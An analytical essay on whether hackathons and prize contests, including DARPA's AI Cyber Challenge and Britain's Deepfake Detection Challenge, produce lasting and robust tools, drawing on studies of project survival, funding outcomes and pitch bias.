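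AI coding tools have changed what a team can show at a hackathon. LeadDev (2025) describes a Berlin hackathon where 21 engineers had three hours and the latest AI tools. Yenny Cheung, a vice-president of engineering, called it the first hackathon where all the demos worked flawlessly.

This is good news for the teams and bad news for the judges. Suppose one prototype in ten is any good, and that 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones run smoothly on stage. A smooth demo then raises the chance that a prototype is good from 10% to 20%. If AI tools make every demo run smoothly, the chance stays at 10%. **A working demo used to be weak evidence of a working tool, and it is getting weaker.**

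Teams could use the time they save by programming with AI to attack their own prototypes. The organisers of a beginners' event described in *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) instead shortened the hackathon to about nine hours because of this saving, and they made no plans for the projects to continue. This was reasonable, since they wanted people to practise programming with AI. Prince and Josh also favour short events, because 12 hours leave little time to polish a demo. They may be right, but a shorter event also leaves less time to find faults in the prototypes.

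### How many projects last

Wilson (2021), in *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?*, reviews Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin's study of 11,889 American student hackathon projects from 2018 and 2019. About 77% of all commits (saved changes to the code) came within the first week, and only 7% of the projects showed any activity six months after the event. The average project had commits on just three different days.

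Nolte and colleagues found an even steeper fall. About 35% of their projects had at least one commit after the event, 17% were still active by the sixth day, and 3.6% (21 of 592) were still active after five months. The two studies' results may differ partly because Nolte and colleagues tracked projects for only about six months, while McIntosh and Hardin could probably count a single change made much later.

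Commits are a crude measure of whether a project is still active. A new commit may only correct a typo before a job interview. A team could also move its work to a new repository (the online folder that holds a project's code), making the project look abandoned in the old one. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses such moves.

*Computational Diplomacy* (2024) seems to contradict these figures. It looked at hackathons devoted to the United Nations' development goals and found that activity in their repositories declined slowly over at least 700 days. But this is an average over all the projects, so a few busy ones could account for it. If 95 out of 100 projects stopped after the event and the other five each made 20 changes a month, the average would be one change per project per month, and it could stay there for years.

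The code may also outlive the project. Imam Mahmoud and colleagues found that 28.8% of the code files created at hackathons later appeared in other projects, but almost 60% of hackathon projects had none of their code reused. Of the reused files, 58% appeared only in small projects and about 9% appeared in a large one. The researchers counted only exact copies, so they missed adapted code.

Defenders of hackathons reasonably argue that abandoned projects are not a complete waste, since developers reuse some of the code. However, reuse doesn't show that the code is robust. Developers who had reused hackathon code mostly found it easy to use, but an easy-to-use login page can still have security flaws, and a developer who reuses the page will copy them.

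In the same researchers' surveys, most participants were satisfied with their event and unlikely to continue the project, so they did not seem to mind leaving their code behind. If they came to learn or to meet people, they had planned to stop when the event ended.

All these counts cover projects from before AI coding agents became common. Agents make it easier to maintain an old prototype but also to start a new one, so the survival rate could have risen or fallen. Halmans and colleagues' dataset covers the past five years and is large enough to help, but their paper gives no continuation rate. They did not check whether any of the code ran, and they leave its quality for other researchers to assess.

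### Which teams carry on

Winning a prize seems to keep a team going for about a week. Nolte and colleagues gave each losing team a score of 0 and each winning team a score of:

1 − (number of prizes / number of teams)

A team that won one of two prizes among 20 teams therefore scored 0.9, and a team that won one of ten prizes scored 0.5. In their model, a score of 0.9 multiplied the odds of further work in the first six days by about 5.3, and a score of 0.5 multiplied them by about 2.5. If a losing team had a 20% chance of doing further work in those six days, a team that scored 0.9 would have a 57% chance and a team that scored 0.5 would have a 39% chance.

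Among the projects that lasted beyond the first week, winning no longer made a detectable difference. Teams that worked intensely in that week tended to abandon their projects earlier. Nolte and colleagues suggest that these teams were polishing their prototypes instead of looking for somewhere to continue the work.

Projects also tended to last longer when the team had a mix of skills, when those skills matched the project, and when the team stated a plan to find users, raise money or start a company. According to the paper, skill-diverse teams were 71% less likely to stop, but that figure compares the two ends of a skill-diversity scale from 0 to 1, and no team scored above 0.8. For a more typical difference between teams, the same model implies a reduction of about 20%. Even that smaller figure is uncertain, because the model included 18 possible factors and only about 100 projects, those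 still active after the first week.

Planning to find users had a clearer effect. At any given time, teams with such a plan were about 42% less likely to stop than other teams. Plans to finish the prototype or add features made no detectable difference, although nearly three-quarters of the teams that stated concrete plans wanted to add features.

A prize looks like a weak way to make a project last, and sponsors might do more by helping teams find users. However, Nolte and colleagues' results are only correlations, and the teams that planned to find users may have cared more about their projects from the start. *Hacktive Matter* (2025) describes a series of science hackathons whose organisers assume that even the most successful events generally fall short of a product ready to deploy. They ended each event with a two- to three-month plan for every participant or group, then held online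 meetings to keep the work moving.

### Finding people

The survival figures are strong evidence that hackathons do not regularly produce lasting tools, but hackathons may still find talented people, which is what some funders mainly care about. On *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a 2023 Manifund appeal to fund Apart's hackathons, the donor Renan Araujo praised the hackathons for helping to find talent and did not think the quality of the projects was the core of their impact.

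By early 2026, Apart Research counted more than 6,000 participants, 55 events and 22 peer-reviewed papers. Its fullest breakdown dates from November 2025, when the totals were:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | more than 5,000 |
| Hackathons | 45 |
| Research reports submitted | 485 |
| Research fellows | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed papers by fellows | 22 |
| Placements at other organisations | 30 |

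Roughly 2% of participants became fellows, and there was about one placement for every 170 participants. Those rates look low partly because most of the 5,000 participants probably never submitted anything. With three people to a team, the 485 reports would account for only about 1,500 of them. Similarly, more than 500 participants produced 70 projects at Apart's January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues.

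Apart Research mostly asks for research reports, and a finished paper needs no maintenance, so counting commits would be an unfair test of these events. The work it highlights includes a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in chatbots and a critique of the cybersecurity tests used on Meta's models. These may help other people build safer tools, but they are not defences that anyone can install.

AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* reports that many participants at an Apart event in June 2026 arrived expecting to ship a product, and that mentors steered them towards research questions. The 65 people who attended submitted 19 projects, including some on deepfake detection and on defences against prompt injection. Apart chose one project for its fellowship, a proposal for regulating AI in a middle-sized power.

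Apart Research tells donors that a hackathon costs about $12,500, a place in its follow-up programme, the Studio, about $1,000, and a fellowship about $5,000. By a rough calculation, the 45 hackathons, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships to date would cost about $1.1 million, or about $38,000 per placement. That could be good value if everyone placed would otherwise have worked outside AI safety. If two-thirds of them would have found similar work anyway, the cost per additional person is about $113,000.

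Nobody knows how much credit hackathons deserve for their participants' later careers. Apart's examples include Sami Jawhar, who joined the evaluation group METR largely because of a hackathon project, and Zainab Ali Majid, who moved from digital forensics to founding an AI security company. But Apart deliberately looks for people with experience in science and engineering, who have other ways into the field. None of the participants in Mexico had published research on AI safety, so if several of them are working in the field in two years, there will be a stronger case for crediting the hackathon.

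Prince and Josh's list of outcomes from London has the same weakness. Two participants applied to Entrepreneurs First, one of the winners was about to start a work trial at the sponsor Workshop Labs, and at least one person was still working on SecureMCP. Workshop Labs also formed an informal research agreement with another sponsor, Geodesic Research. The organisers had to bring the two together, but not necessarily through a hackathon. The event took place in September 2025, and Prince and Josh published their account before a follow-up event that November. At that point, most of the projects that were eventually abandoned in McIntosh and Hardin's data would have been only weeks old.

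Organisers could get much better evidence by using a lottery. Apart Research says it has more qualified applicants than it can support. It could test its fellowship by choosing at random among applicants it considers equally promising, then comparing the careers of those it accepted and those it turned away. To test the hackathon itself, an organiser with 160 registrations and 30 places could allocate the places at random and make the same comparison. Organisers who want to interview everyone and pick the best would dislike this, but they could use the lottery only for borderline cases.

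### Survival and robustness

None of the continuation studies tested the quality of the surviving projects. The factors that Nolte and colleagues link to survival are mostly the team's skills and ambitions, and a skilled, ambitious team can still be wrong about how well its tool resists attack.

Some tools must at least be maintained to do lasting good. A deepfake detector that nobody updates will fall behind new generators, and an abandoned filter will face attacks its makers never saw. Other tools can do lasting good without upkeep. If Crux correctly rewrites a program in Rust, the program stays rewritten even if Crux disappears the next day.

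Weak tools could even be more likely to survive after a hackathon. Suppose two teams build similar filters against prompt injection. One spends the following week attacking its own filter, finds that it fails, and abandons it. The other never tests its filter and keeps adding features. Six months later, only the untested filter is still active, so a funder looking for active projects will find that one.

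Researchers could test whether the hackathon projects that survive were harder to break from the start by attacking old prototypes. They could take abandoned and still-active projects from the same hackathons and restore each to its state on the last day of the event, since the active ones have had months to improve. A red team that did not know which projects had survived would then spend the same time attacking each. Much of the material already exists, because the repositories in Halmans and colleagues' dataset record when each change was made, though many of the prototypes may no longer run. If the surviving projects had been harder to break from the start, funders could treat continued work as an easily checked sign of quality. If not, continued work would show only that somebody had stayed interested.

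## What became of prize-winning systems

Most hackathon teams stop work within days, but they have only a weekend and little money. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave teams two years to build systems that automatically find and repair software flaws, and offered about $30 million in prizes. It is therefore a fairer test of whether a contest can produce lasting tools.

### Almost six days without human help

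In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The systems searched 53 software projects based on widely used open-source programs, and 48 of these counted towards the score. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that an AI model could not reproduce them from its training data.

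The points reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, proving that it exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a warning from another tool is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

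Proofs, patches and verdicts earned full points if they arrived immediately and half if they arrived at the last minute. The organisers also reduced a system's total on each project if many of its submissions were wrong. A system that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These figures fit the formula:

share of points kept = 1 − (1 − accuracy)⁴

The formula hardly punishes an occasional mistake, but a system that was right only 20% of the time would lose 41% of its points.

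In the 2024 semi-final, a system got credit for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which put systems that were good at patching at a disadvantage. The organisers dropped this condition in the final and tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams. A patch that blocked only one way of triggering a flaw could therefore fail because a rival had found another.

### What decided the final

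| Team | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether a system kept running. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored in all seven phases of the final. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori kept up at first but made little progress after the third and fourth phases. The likely cause was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing.

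Other teams lost points to equally mundane faults. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but came sixth, because a bug in how its system submitted patches lost it most of the points for patches. Lacrosse's system stopped working when the computer that assigned its tasks ran out of memory. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

Accuracy penalties decided second place. Before penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. But only about 32% of Theori's patches were correct. The resulting 16.3-point penalty dropped it to third, where the prize was $1.5 million less than for second.

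To find out how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried standard methods on all 63 planted flaws. Fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until something goes wrong, triggered 34 of them. Two AI patching tools, one of them the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, correctly repaired 31 and 33. The researchers concluded that a system applying these methods reliably could have finished in the top three.

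That conclusion is an estimate, because each method ran alone in a laboratory, the researchers pooled the results of three attempts, and the patching tools received a working proof of every flaw. "Reliably" is also a high standard, which most of the finalists could not meet after two years. The explanations for the crashes are uncertain too, because teams gave the organisers only part of their systems' records.

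Many of the study's researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which also supported the work with a gift. Their co-authors included the contest's organisers and members of two other finalist teams. The study's finding that the winner was the best-engineered system suits Team Atlanta, but its finding that standard methods could handle about half of the flaws is less flattering.

### A contest that did not reward show

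The final counts against the view that contests favour tools that demonstrate well. The top three systems seemed close in the early phases, and a judge who had watched only a short demonstration could easily have thought they were equally good. The difference appeared only when the systems had to keep working on large, inconvenient programs.

The critics' third premise is that teams build for the judges and neglect everything else. In this contest, building for the judges meant preventing crashes, avoiding false reports and writing patches that worked, all of which a user would want. In terms of the earlier effort model, the rules directly rewarded much of the work that a weekend contest doesn't reward.

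But this static test did not measure robustness under adversaries, which is different from reliability. DARPA reports that the teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the semi-final and 86% in the final. This is impressive progress, though both the AI models and the tasks changed between the two rounds.

Automatic scoring also misses some bad patches. Zhang and colleagues checked the output of the two laboratory patching tools by hand and found that 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped a program from hanging by limiting how many times a loop could run, without correcting the mistake that made it run forever. The top two teams did better in the contest, but about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of those from Trail of Bits still failed.

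A developer who installs a patch like that may stop looking for the flaw, and an intruder can read the patch to learn where to look. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could have systems attack each other's patches. This would add the adaptive attackers that this contest lacked and give teams a reason to look for weaknesses in their own patches.

### Why nobody else could run the winners

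A winning tool can go unused because it does not work on users' problems, because users cannot run it, or because nobody is paid to maintain it. These failures look alike from outside but need different remedies.

Suppose half of all winning tools work on real problems, outsiders can run 40% of those, and somebody pays to maintain 30% of the tools they can run. Only 6% of winners would stay in use. With the other two rates unchanged, that figure would rise to 12% if better contests made every winner work, 15% if outsiders could run every working tool, or 20% if somebody paid to maintain every tool outsiders could run.

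For the AI Cyber Challenge, the main obstacle at first was running the systems. All seven teams released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that over half a year later the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. They give three reasons:

1. *Duplicated infrastructure.* Each team had built its own version of the same supporting services, such as software to track spending on AI models. When a model provider or cloud company changes something, each team has to update its own version.

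2. *A cloud that no longer existed.* The systems were designed for the contest's cloud computing environment, which had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.

3. *Monolithic design.* Each system was a single tangle of connected parts. A researcher who wanted one team's flaw-finder and another's patching tool could not easily take them out and combine them.

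"Largely unusable" is slightly harsh. Three teams had released versions that run on a single machine, and a fourth had published a guide to running its system that way, though the winner had done neither.

The critics' third premise is more convincing here. The rules rewarded systems that ran without interruption on one particular cloud with a budget of up to $135,000, and the teams designed their systems for those conditions. A volunteer who maintains a small software library has neither that cloud nor that budget. Without spending limits, running one of these systems can cost more than $1,000 an hour in model fees.

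Chin and colleagues built a common framework called OSS-CRS and moved the main bug-finding parts of Atlantis onto it. They ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects using one computer, with a limit of 24 hours per project and $50 in model fees per run. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. If each project had one run, the model fees came to at most $400, or $40 per bug. When the researchers wrote up the results, developers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to reports of the other six.

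Atlantis still worked once someone had made it possible to run. One person moved its three flaw-finding parts in a little over eight working days, not counting the time spent building the framework. That labor would cost little compared with the $4 million first prize, though someone unfamiliar with the code would probably have needed much longer.

Chin and colleagues also have close ties to Team Atlanta, so they were testing their own team's system on a framework they had designed. They did not run an ordinary fuzzer or a general-purpose coding agent on the same eight projects, so the ten bugs show that Atlantis could find real flaws on one machine, but not that it found more than a cheaper tool would have. An independent group could settle this by repeating the test with Atlantis, another finalist's system and a current coding agent, all on the same budget.

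### Who kept the systems going

Chin (2026), in conference slides also titled *OSS-CRS*, classed two of the seven released systems as active, three as inactive and two as archived. A survival rate of two in seven is much higher than that of hackathon projects, but seven systems are too few to establish a general rate.

That spring, Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, was taking on some of the technology, the OSS-CRS framework. According to Georgia Tech (2026), the arrangement includes mentoring, meetings and publicity. These can help a project find contributors, but they do not pay a maintainer's salary.

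By May, OpenSSF also hosted Fuzzing Brain's system and had accepted a third tool from the contest. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives these totals for flaws found since the final:

| Team | Place in the final | Flaws found afterwards | Confirmed or fixed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 25 in 16 projects | 17 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 62 in 26 projects | at least 43 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 22, including 12 related to the Linux kernel | not given |

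Fuzzing Brain's total is more than twice the winner's, which suggests that a team's place in the final is a poor guide to how useful its work will be a year later. This does not show that Fuzzing Brain is the better system, because nobody knows how much time or money each team spent on the search. Fuzzing Brain's simple design may have helped, since it consisted largely of separate scripts that needed little else to run.

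These are real flaws in real programs, which is better evidence than a contest score. But a list of successes does not show how many false alarms the tools raised or how many flaws they missed that an intruder might find.

Somebody also has to check what the tools find. The curl project, which makes data-transfer software, ended its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. After the final, OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a security organisation where Woeste works, to deal with possible flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA had initially counted 18 of these. The fund and a specialist firm, Ada Logics, eventually reproduced 27, but some turned out not to matter for security. For example, the developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect errors when processing them, so a bug that only caused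 an error did not count as a security flaw.

AI-written patches need checking too. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 of them by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed all automated tests. An open-source project that cannot pay for this kind of review may be better off without the tool.

DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. This was sensible, but it was less than 5% of the main prize money, and a payment for integrating a tool does not cover its upkeep in later years.

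### People and ideas that moved on

The contest may have had more influence through its participants than through the released code. Taesoo Kim and several other members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft and worked on MDASH, a system that uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to find flaws and propose fixes. Kim, who also co-wrote both studies of the contest systems, says in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that the contest influenced everything the group has done at Microsoft.

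Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) announced a private preview of MDASH in May. One lesson the company took from the contest was how much engineering it takes to make a general-purpose AI model do professional security work. MDASH also deals with the problem that arose with Apache POI by having one agent argue, as a defensive developer might, that a suspected flaw is intended behaviour, while another argues that it is worth fixing.

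By November, GitHub and Microsoft had tried MDASH on six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which went privately to the developers.

Theori, which placed third, also had a business that could continue its work. According to a September 2026 company press release on Business Wire, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications*, DARPA chose Theori's subsidiary Xint to examine messaging apps used by the US military. As part of its application, Xint scanned Signal's Android app for an hour and found three flaws that could crash it. Signal's developers have since fixed them.

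Defenders of contests can count these outcomes as success, because the participants stayed in the field and now have employers or customers who pay for the work. A small open-source project may benefit less if the best version of the technology is commercial. The contest's contribution is also hard to determine. Kim had worked on software security for years, and Theori was founded in 2016, so both might have built similar tools without the contest.

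### Other prizes

Nomorobo, which blocks automated phone calls, was a joint winner of the US Federal Trade Commission's Robocall Challenge in 2013. Its inventor, Aaron Foss, turned it into a commercial service. Robocallers keep changing their numbers, so a call blocker soon becomes useless if nobody updates it. Regular income from customers gives the company a reason to keep updating Nomorobo.

The same agency's 2024 Voice Cloning Challenge divided $35,000 among three winning proposals for protecting people from AI copies of their voices. One was a detector, and another would add subtle distortions to recordings to make a voice harder to copy. Forgers can adapt to both, so both would need continued updates. An equal share of the prize, less than $12,000, would pay an engineer to do that work for only a short time.

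The system that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 blended many models and predicted film ratings with about 10% less error than Netflix's own system. Netflix never put the full blend into service. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work, although the company did use two methods from an earlier stage of the contest. The contest's measure did not include the cost of running a system.

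A blend of winning models can be practical to use. Lipstein's *Life beyond the leaderboard* describes a contest to forecast disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. A combination of the top entries had 30% less error than the existing model. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, worked with one of the winners to combine the top two models and now publishes the resulting predictions in real time.

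Lipstein is a co-founder of the contest platform DrivenData, and the article gives examples of what happened after its contests without saying what share of winners people still use. But the examples do show what successful adoption involved:

- *Testing under the user's conditions.* In a contest to detect spacecraft in images, entries ran under limits that imitated the hardware of a NASA spacecraft. NASA later put the second-placed entry on a small satellite. The AI Cyber Challenge did the opposite, giving teams far more computing power than most of the intended users have.

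- *Paying someone to finish the tool.* After a contest to identify animals in footage from wildlife cameras, DrivenData worked with the winner and conservation groups to simplify the best model and build a web application around it. The application has more than 350 users and has processed over a million images and videos.

- *Planning before the result.* Lipstein advises sponsors to decide in advance who will take a good result forward, and to have the winning code documented so that other people can reproduce it.

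Nobody is trying to defeat these tools, so a good entry can stay useful for years with modest upkeep. A deepfake detector or a chatbot filter needs the same finishing work, plus someone to update it as attackers adapt. IQT Labs' FakeFinder got a web page and an audit, but its owner still archived it within two years.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests add a track with limited computing resources for individual developers and small teams. Organisers could also test whether outsiders can use each system. They could give every finalist's code to a developer outside the team, along with an ordinary computer, $50 in model fees and two days, and award points only for the flaws that the developer finds and fixes. Teams would then have a reason to write clear instructions and make their systems run without the contest's cloud before the prizes are awarded.

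## Whether demonstrations steer the money

Most contest prizes are too small to keep a tool up to date for long. The larger sums come from police forces and companies that buy tools, and from investors and grant-makers who fund their developers. Critics believe this money goes to whoever gives a good demonstration. One way to check is to look at Britain's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a government programme unconnected with Facebook's contest of the same name, because officials have described most of its steps since 2024.

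### Six demonstrations in a nightclub

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge with the science and technology department, the Alan Turing Institute and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that connects police and officials with technology suppliers. ACE's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) lists five questions for entrants, including how to identify which parts of a file are fake, how to prove where a genuine file came from, and how software could help human examiners.

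Teams had eight weeks and a platform with about two million real and synthetic files for training and testing, according to *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a 2025 government case study. Seventeen teams sent in entries, and the organisers chose six to demonstrate theirs.

The showcase took place on 17 July 2024 at the Ministry of Sound, a London nightclub. Accelerated Capability Environment's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024) reports that more than 200 people from government departments, national security and policing attended. A technology minister, eight days into the job, visited several of the teams.

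Four of the six entries then went into benchmark testing and user trials. They came from the consultancy Frazer-Nash, Oxford Wave Research, the University of Southampton and the software company Naimuri. Some were existing products and others were early prototypes.

The government held the showcase before the tests, which critics could object to, but 11 of the 17 teams were already out before the showcase, and it can have eliminated at most two more. The official accounts do not explain either cut. The organisers may have picked the six teams for the showcase using test scores or written descriptions. IBM and Open Origins, the two teams missing from the trials, had not necessarily failed. For example, an entry that proves where genuine pictures come from would not fit a benchmark for detectors.

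The order of tests and demonstrations still matters. Suppose 100 teams, 20 of them with a robust tool, apply to a buyer who can fund ten. A test passes 90% of robust tools and 10% of weak ones, and a demonstration reveals nothing about robustness.

| Order | Tools tested | Tools funded | Robust tools funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, then test | 10 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Test, then demonstration | 100 | 10 | 6.9 |

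About 69% of the funded tools are robust whether the buyer tests every tool or only those selected through demonstrations, so starting with demonstrations doesn't make the buyer more likely to fund a bad one. But a buyer who starts with demonstrations misses most of the good tools, because nobody ever tests them. Testing every tool costs ten times as much, though running a cheap benchmark on all 100 and a serious attack on the best 20 would recover much of the loss.

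### A test became the main result

The organisers concluded that test data closer to real operations would have helped, which matters because detectors have done badly on material in circulation. They acted on this conclusion when the government wanted to improve EVITA, a tool for detecting AI-made video, text and audio. ACE stopped aiming for volume and built a smaller, reusable "gold standard" dataset.

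Naimuri advised on that work while its own entry was in trials. If officials use the same dataset to compare suppliers, they will have to make sure Naimuri gains no advantage from having seen it.

By September 2025 the Home Office was presenting a tool for evaluating detectors as one of the challenge's main achievements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister said the tool would help officials decide what to buy and that the government was considering it as a possible global standard (Phillips, 2025). This fits the defenders' view that a contest's by-products can outlast its winning entries.

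The second round put more weight on testing. ID Tech Wire's *UK Opens Registration for Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2025) describes two stages, a benchmark and a scenario exercise. techUK's call for entrants, *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*, asked for tools that could identify deepfakes "with accuracy, speed, and reliability" but did not set a minimum score.

The exercise lasted four days in January 2026 at Microsoft's London offices. Sixteen teams faced five scenarios, each with its own dataset, which the organisers released at different times, according to Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*. The subjects included election security, fraudulent documents and identifying victims. The government counted more than 350 participants and ACE more than 450.

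Working on surprise material under time pressure is a much harder test than giving a prepared talk, but it tests people and software together. Experienced analysts could do well with a mediocre detector, and a police force that then bought the detector might not get the same results without those analysts. To separate the two effects, the organisers could have had some teams swap tools for one scenario.

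A week later, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* (2026) announced that the government was "set to develop" a framework for evaluating detectors against threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. Two weeks after that, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (2026) described the framework as launched, with results still to come.

According to Phillips (2026), in *Disinformation*, the evaluation measures accuracy, false positive and false negative rates, resilience to adversarial attacks, and how usable a tool is when investigators have a large number of files. These measures are close to what reformers of contests ask for. It is unclear whether evaluators test every detector on the same altered files or pay people to attack each detector.

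Outsiders will find this hard to check, because Phillips told Parliament in another answer that the government would not publish the framework, since forgers could exploit it. That concern is reasonable, and secrecy also keeps suppliers from tuning their products to the test. But the government wants to use the framework to set expectations for industry, and companies need to know what those expectations are to meet them. Officials could publish the error rates they require and each product's results, while keeping the test files and methods of attack secret. Kaggle similarly publishes a ranking but withholds the private test data.

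### What the government has bought

None of the official accounts names a detector that the government bought because of the challenge. In December 2025, Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new Deepfake Detection Challenge* still described the four entries from 2024 as in testing and trials, but it drew on the government's earlier case study and may have just repeated it. In June 2026 the government was still "exploring technical solutions" through the challenge, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

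Two contracts from 2026 involve organisations from these events, but neither is for a detector. The Home Office's *Private Sector Partner (PSP) for the Accelerated capability Environment (ACE)* (2026) concerns a company to work with the unit that helped run the challenge. *Ingenium begins two-year UK gov’t contract for biometric testing and assurance* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Ingenium, a laboratory that took part in the January event, has started testing biometric systems for the government. Ingenium's participation does not show that the event led to the contract.

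A purchase could also have escaped notice, because police forces buy their own software and the Home Office keeps no central record of their AI contracts, according to Jones (2026), in *National Crime Agency and Police*. The money available includes £50 million for police technology in areas such as facial recognition, deepfake detection and control rooms, according to Hanson (2026), in *Police*, and another £115 million over three years for a national centre for AI in policing, according to Jones. The centre is supposed to publish a register of the AI tools that forces use and how each was tested before use. If the register appears and is complete, it will show whether the 2024 finalists sold anything and whether their tools were tested first.

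So far the British case is poor evidence for the critics' fourth premise. The finalists won further trials, and the clearest product of the challenge is a way of testing detectors. The case gives the defenders little support either, since more than two years after the showcase no official account has given accuracy figures for any of the four tools. Ministers do not seem to regard detection as solved. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that they turned down a ban at the end of November 2026 because they said there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. Enforcing a criminal law takes firmer proof than sorting files in an investigation, so a detector could be worth buying and still not be good enough for a court.

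Buyers elsewhere have less information. *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a market study commissioned by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, found that the industry is young. According to Biometric Update's summary, *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*, about 83% of suppliers are small or very small companies, and suppliers report accuracy in different ways on different test data. Buyers who can't compare scores may well rely on demonstrations instead. Some American suppliers also felt shut out of British challenges and procurement because they first had to join government purchasing frameworks.

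### Investors at hackathons

In AI safety, investors sometimes help run contests. In 2024, Apart Research held a weekend hackathon with collaborators from the investment firm Juniper Ventures to find ideas that could become safety companies. It drew 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries. According to Apart Research, each team wrote a four-page report on the problem, why its solution would work and what could go wrong, and could add experiments or a demonstration.

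The organisers picked winners with a statistical model that corrects for harsh and generous reviewers. If one reviewer usually marks a point lower than the others, the model raises that reviewer's marks. This removes some of the luck in who reads which report, but it can't correct for a bias that all the reviewers share, such as a tendency to slightly overrate polished ideas.

Most of the published comments concern customers, competitors and the size of the market, but some reviewers also asked whether the technology would work. One reviewed a proposed system to check whether people or AI had made online content, and asked how accurate its decisions were on existing datasets. Another reviewed a scheme to give AI models traceable identities, and asked whether a malicious user could forge them. These were the right questions, but the organisers featured both projects, so a team evidently did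 not need to have the answers yet.

A reviewer of ÆLIGN, a tool for controlling groups of AI agents, thought that the written report undersold the idea and that the demo represented it better. Had the organisers judged only reports, they might have undervalued the project.

Prince and Josh, who ran the London hackathon, turned away most applicants before anyone gave a demo, as the organisers of the British challenge had done. The prizes were small, so the introduction to investors was probably worth more to a team that hoped to start a company.

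Prince and Josh also name organisations that back safety companies, including Seldon Lab and the Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Seldon Lab ended its programme with an afternoon of pitches, while the Alignment Project invited written proposals in 2025 for grants of up to £1 million. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also asked for written applications that year, when it planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research. Its applicants began with a statement of no more than 300 words.

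Written proposals give a funder time to check claims and give confident speakers no advantage, but they do not require anyone to attack the tool. AI can also write a fluent proposal for almost any team, so fluency is as weak a signal as a smooth demo. A track record is better evidence if it includes earlier tools that survived attack, but a funder who insists on one will mostly pay established people, and hackathons exist partly to find people who are not yet established.

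### How presenters sway judges

Outside AI safety, Chia-Jung Tsay tested how much presentation matters in *Visuals Dominate Investor Decisions about Entrepreneurial Pitches* (2021) by asking people to identify the winners of real pitch competitions. Some saw silent video, while others got the sound or a transcript. Participants tended to think what a founder said would matter most, but those who watched the silent video were best at picking the winners.

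This is striking evidence about judges, because someone who cannot hear a pitch cannot tell what the product does. It does not show that the judges chose badly. Confidence on stage might go with competence, and Tsay's participants were guessing who had won, not which company later succeeded.

In *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (2014), Brooks, Huang and colleagues studied 90 pitches from three American competitions and found that men were about 60% more likely than women to succeed. That gap could reflect differences between the companies, so they also ran an experiment in which participants watched pitch videos with identical scripts, narrated by either a man or a woman. About 68% chose to fund the venture with the male voice and 32% the one with the female voice. In the competitions and a further experiment, good looks helped men but made no detectable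 difference for women.

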